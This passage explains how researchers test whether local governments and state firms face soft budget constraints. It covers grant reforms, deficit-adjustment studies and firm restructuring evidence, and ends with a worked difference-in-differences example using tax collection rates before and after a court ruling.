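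Testing for tax effort requires different data: the share of billed taxes the town collects, how long it waits before pursuing late payers, how often it revalues property and, recorded separately, the tax rate.

Ordinary grants are the main rival explanation for low local taxes in places that get more state money. In *Fiscal transfers to local governments and the distribution of economic activity*, Lyytikäinen, Ramboer and Toikka studied a reform of Finland's municipal grants that changed what each municipality received for reasons outside its control. Municipalities with higher grants lowered their taxes and fees and spent more. They also gained private-sector jobs, at a cost of about €33,000 per job. We would therefore expect places that get more state money to have lower taxes even if no council had ever counted on a bailout.

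When the town that chooses how much revenue to raise received a fixed grant of 35, it cut its revenue from 100 to 85, which is not a sign of a soft budget constraint. When it received the same 35 as a transfer covering half its deficit, it cut its revenue to 50. A researcher therefore has to compare how revenue responds to money that arrives regardless of the deficit with how it responds to money that arrives only if there is a deficit.

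Austria's tax-sharing rules weight population in a way that creates a jump, so nearly identical municipalities on either side of it can receive different amounts per resident. *Do Equalisation Payments Affect Subnational Borrowing?* uses this jump to test whether dependence on transfers leads to debt. The jump rules out reverse causation, since a town's debt does not change its population weight. But dependence on transfers is an indirect measure of whether a town expects a bailout, and a town with more money may simply need to borrow less.

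Another approach measures who eventually pays for deficits, rather than expectations of a bailout. Higher local revenue, lower spending or larger grants must later cover every deficit. Suppose that after a deficit of 100, a typical town cuts later spending by 60 and raises 15 more in taxes, while its grants rise by 25. The higher-level government then covers about a quarter of an additional deficit.

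Buettner and Wildasin (2005), in *The Dynamics of Municipal Fiscal Adjustment*, tracked how more than 1,000 American municipalities adjusted to deficits over a quarter of a century. Much of the adjustment came from later changes in the municipalities' own spending, as one would expect under fairly hard budget constraints. But the method describes the response to an average deficit, and a higher-level government that ignores small deficits may still cover very large ones.

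### What the evidence on firms adds

Researchers tested the theory on firms first, when the former socialist countries were cutting off subsidies. Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell reviewed these studies in 2002 and found that firms with harder budgets generally restructured more. The studies measured hardness in different ways, including subsidies, unpaid taxes and bank credit, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing. Many of them have the same reverse causation problem as studies of towns, since governments tend to subsidise the firms furthest from recovery.

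It is also hard to tell why a firm has surplus workers. Some may be there because managers had no reason to economise, and others because a politician wanted them employed, as in Shleifer and Vishny's account. Suppose a state firm loses 100 a year and would lose only 60 without its surplus workers. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 40 to weak effort, and the accounts alone do not show how much is due to each cause.

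The same difficulty arises with governments, since a council may be overstaffed because it expects a bailout or because national law fixes the number of teachers per pupil. As with firms, researchers also have to add up all the channels of help. Improvement is harder to measure in governments, however. A firm that makes the same goods with fewer people has clearly improved, but a town that spends less may only have closed its library, so researchers have to measure services as well as costs.

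### Testing a new case

Suppose an official wants to know whether the towns in one state have a soft budget constraint. The work might go in this order.

1. List every form of help over at least ten years, by town, date and amount: grants, guarantees, rolled-over loans, uncollected taxes. Include requests that the state refused. When Sweden later offered help on strict conditions, it turned down 23 municipalities, which gave them a signal as well.
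2. Collect each town's tax rates, the share of taxes it collects, its spending, its borrowing and some measure of its services, starting several years before the first rescue.
3. Look for signs of what councils expected. Budget forecasts that already include a grant nobody has approved are the best of these, and an anonymous survey or rating agencies' reports can add to them.
4. Find an event that changed the chance of rescue for some towns and not for others, for reasons unrelated to their finances. A court ruling or a change in the law is better than a rescue, because a rescue follows trouble.
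5. Compare how the two groups behaved before and after the event, with taxes, spending and borrowing kept apart.

For example, a court might rule that the state is not liable for the debts of towns with fewer than 10,000 people, while nothing changes for larger towns.

| | Taxes collected before the ruling | Taxes collected after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small towns | 90% | 94% | +4 points |
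| Larger towns | 91% | 92% | +1 point |

The small towns would probably have gained one point anyway, as the larger towns did, perhaps because the economy improved. The other three points are the estimated effect of losing the hope of rescue. The estimate is believable only if the two groups had similar trends before the ruling, so the official should make the same comparison for an earlier year with no such ruling. A three-point gap in that year too would mean that something else was causing the small towns' larger gain.

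If collection, spending and borrowing change by the same amount in both groups, that counts against a soft budget constraint, provided the data are good enough to have revealed an effect. An estimate of zero is informative if its margin of error is half a point, but not if it is six points. It also counts against a soft constraint if towns regularly close their own deficits while their grants stay the same, or if debts were rising just as fast in towns with no prospect of help.

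A result of no change can also mean that nobody fully believed the ruling. In the running example, a council that lowers its estimate of a rescue from 90% to 50% still makes no effort, so its behaviour does not change and its constraint remains soft. The evidence on expectations from step three is therefore needed to interpret the result. If it shows that the small towns expected a rescue before the ruling but not after it, and they still collect the same share of their taxes, then expected rescue was not what held collection down. The cause may be a shortage of staff, or residents who cannot pay, and a stricter no-rescue rule would fix neither.
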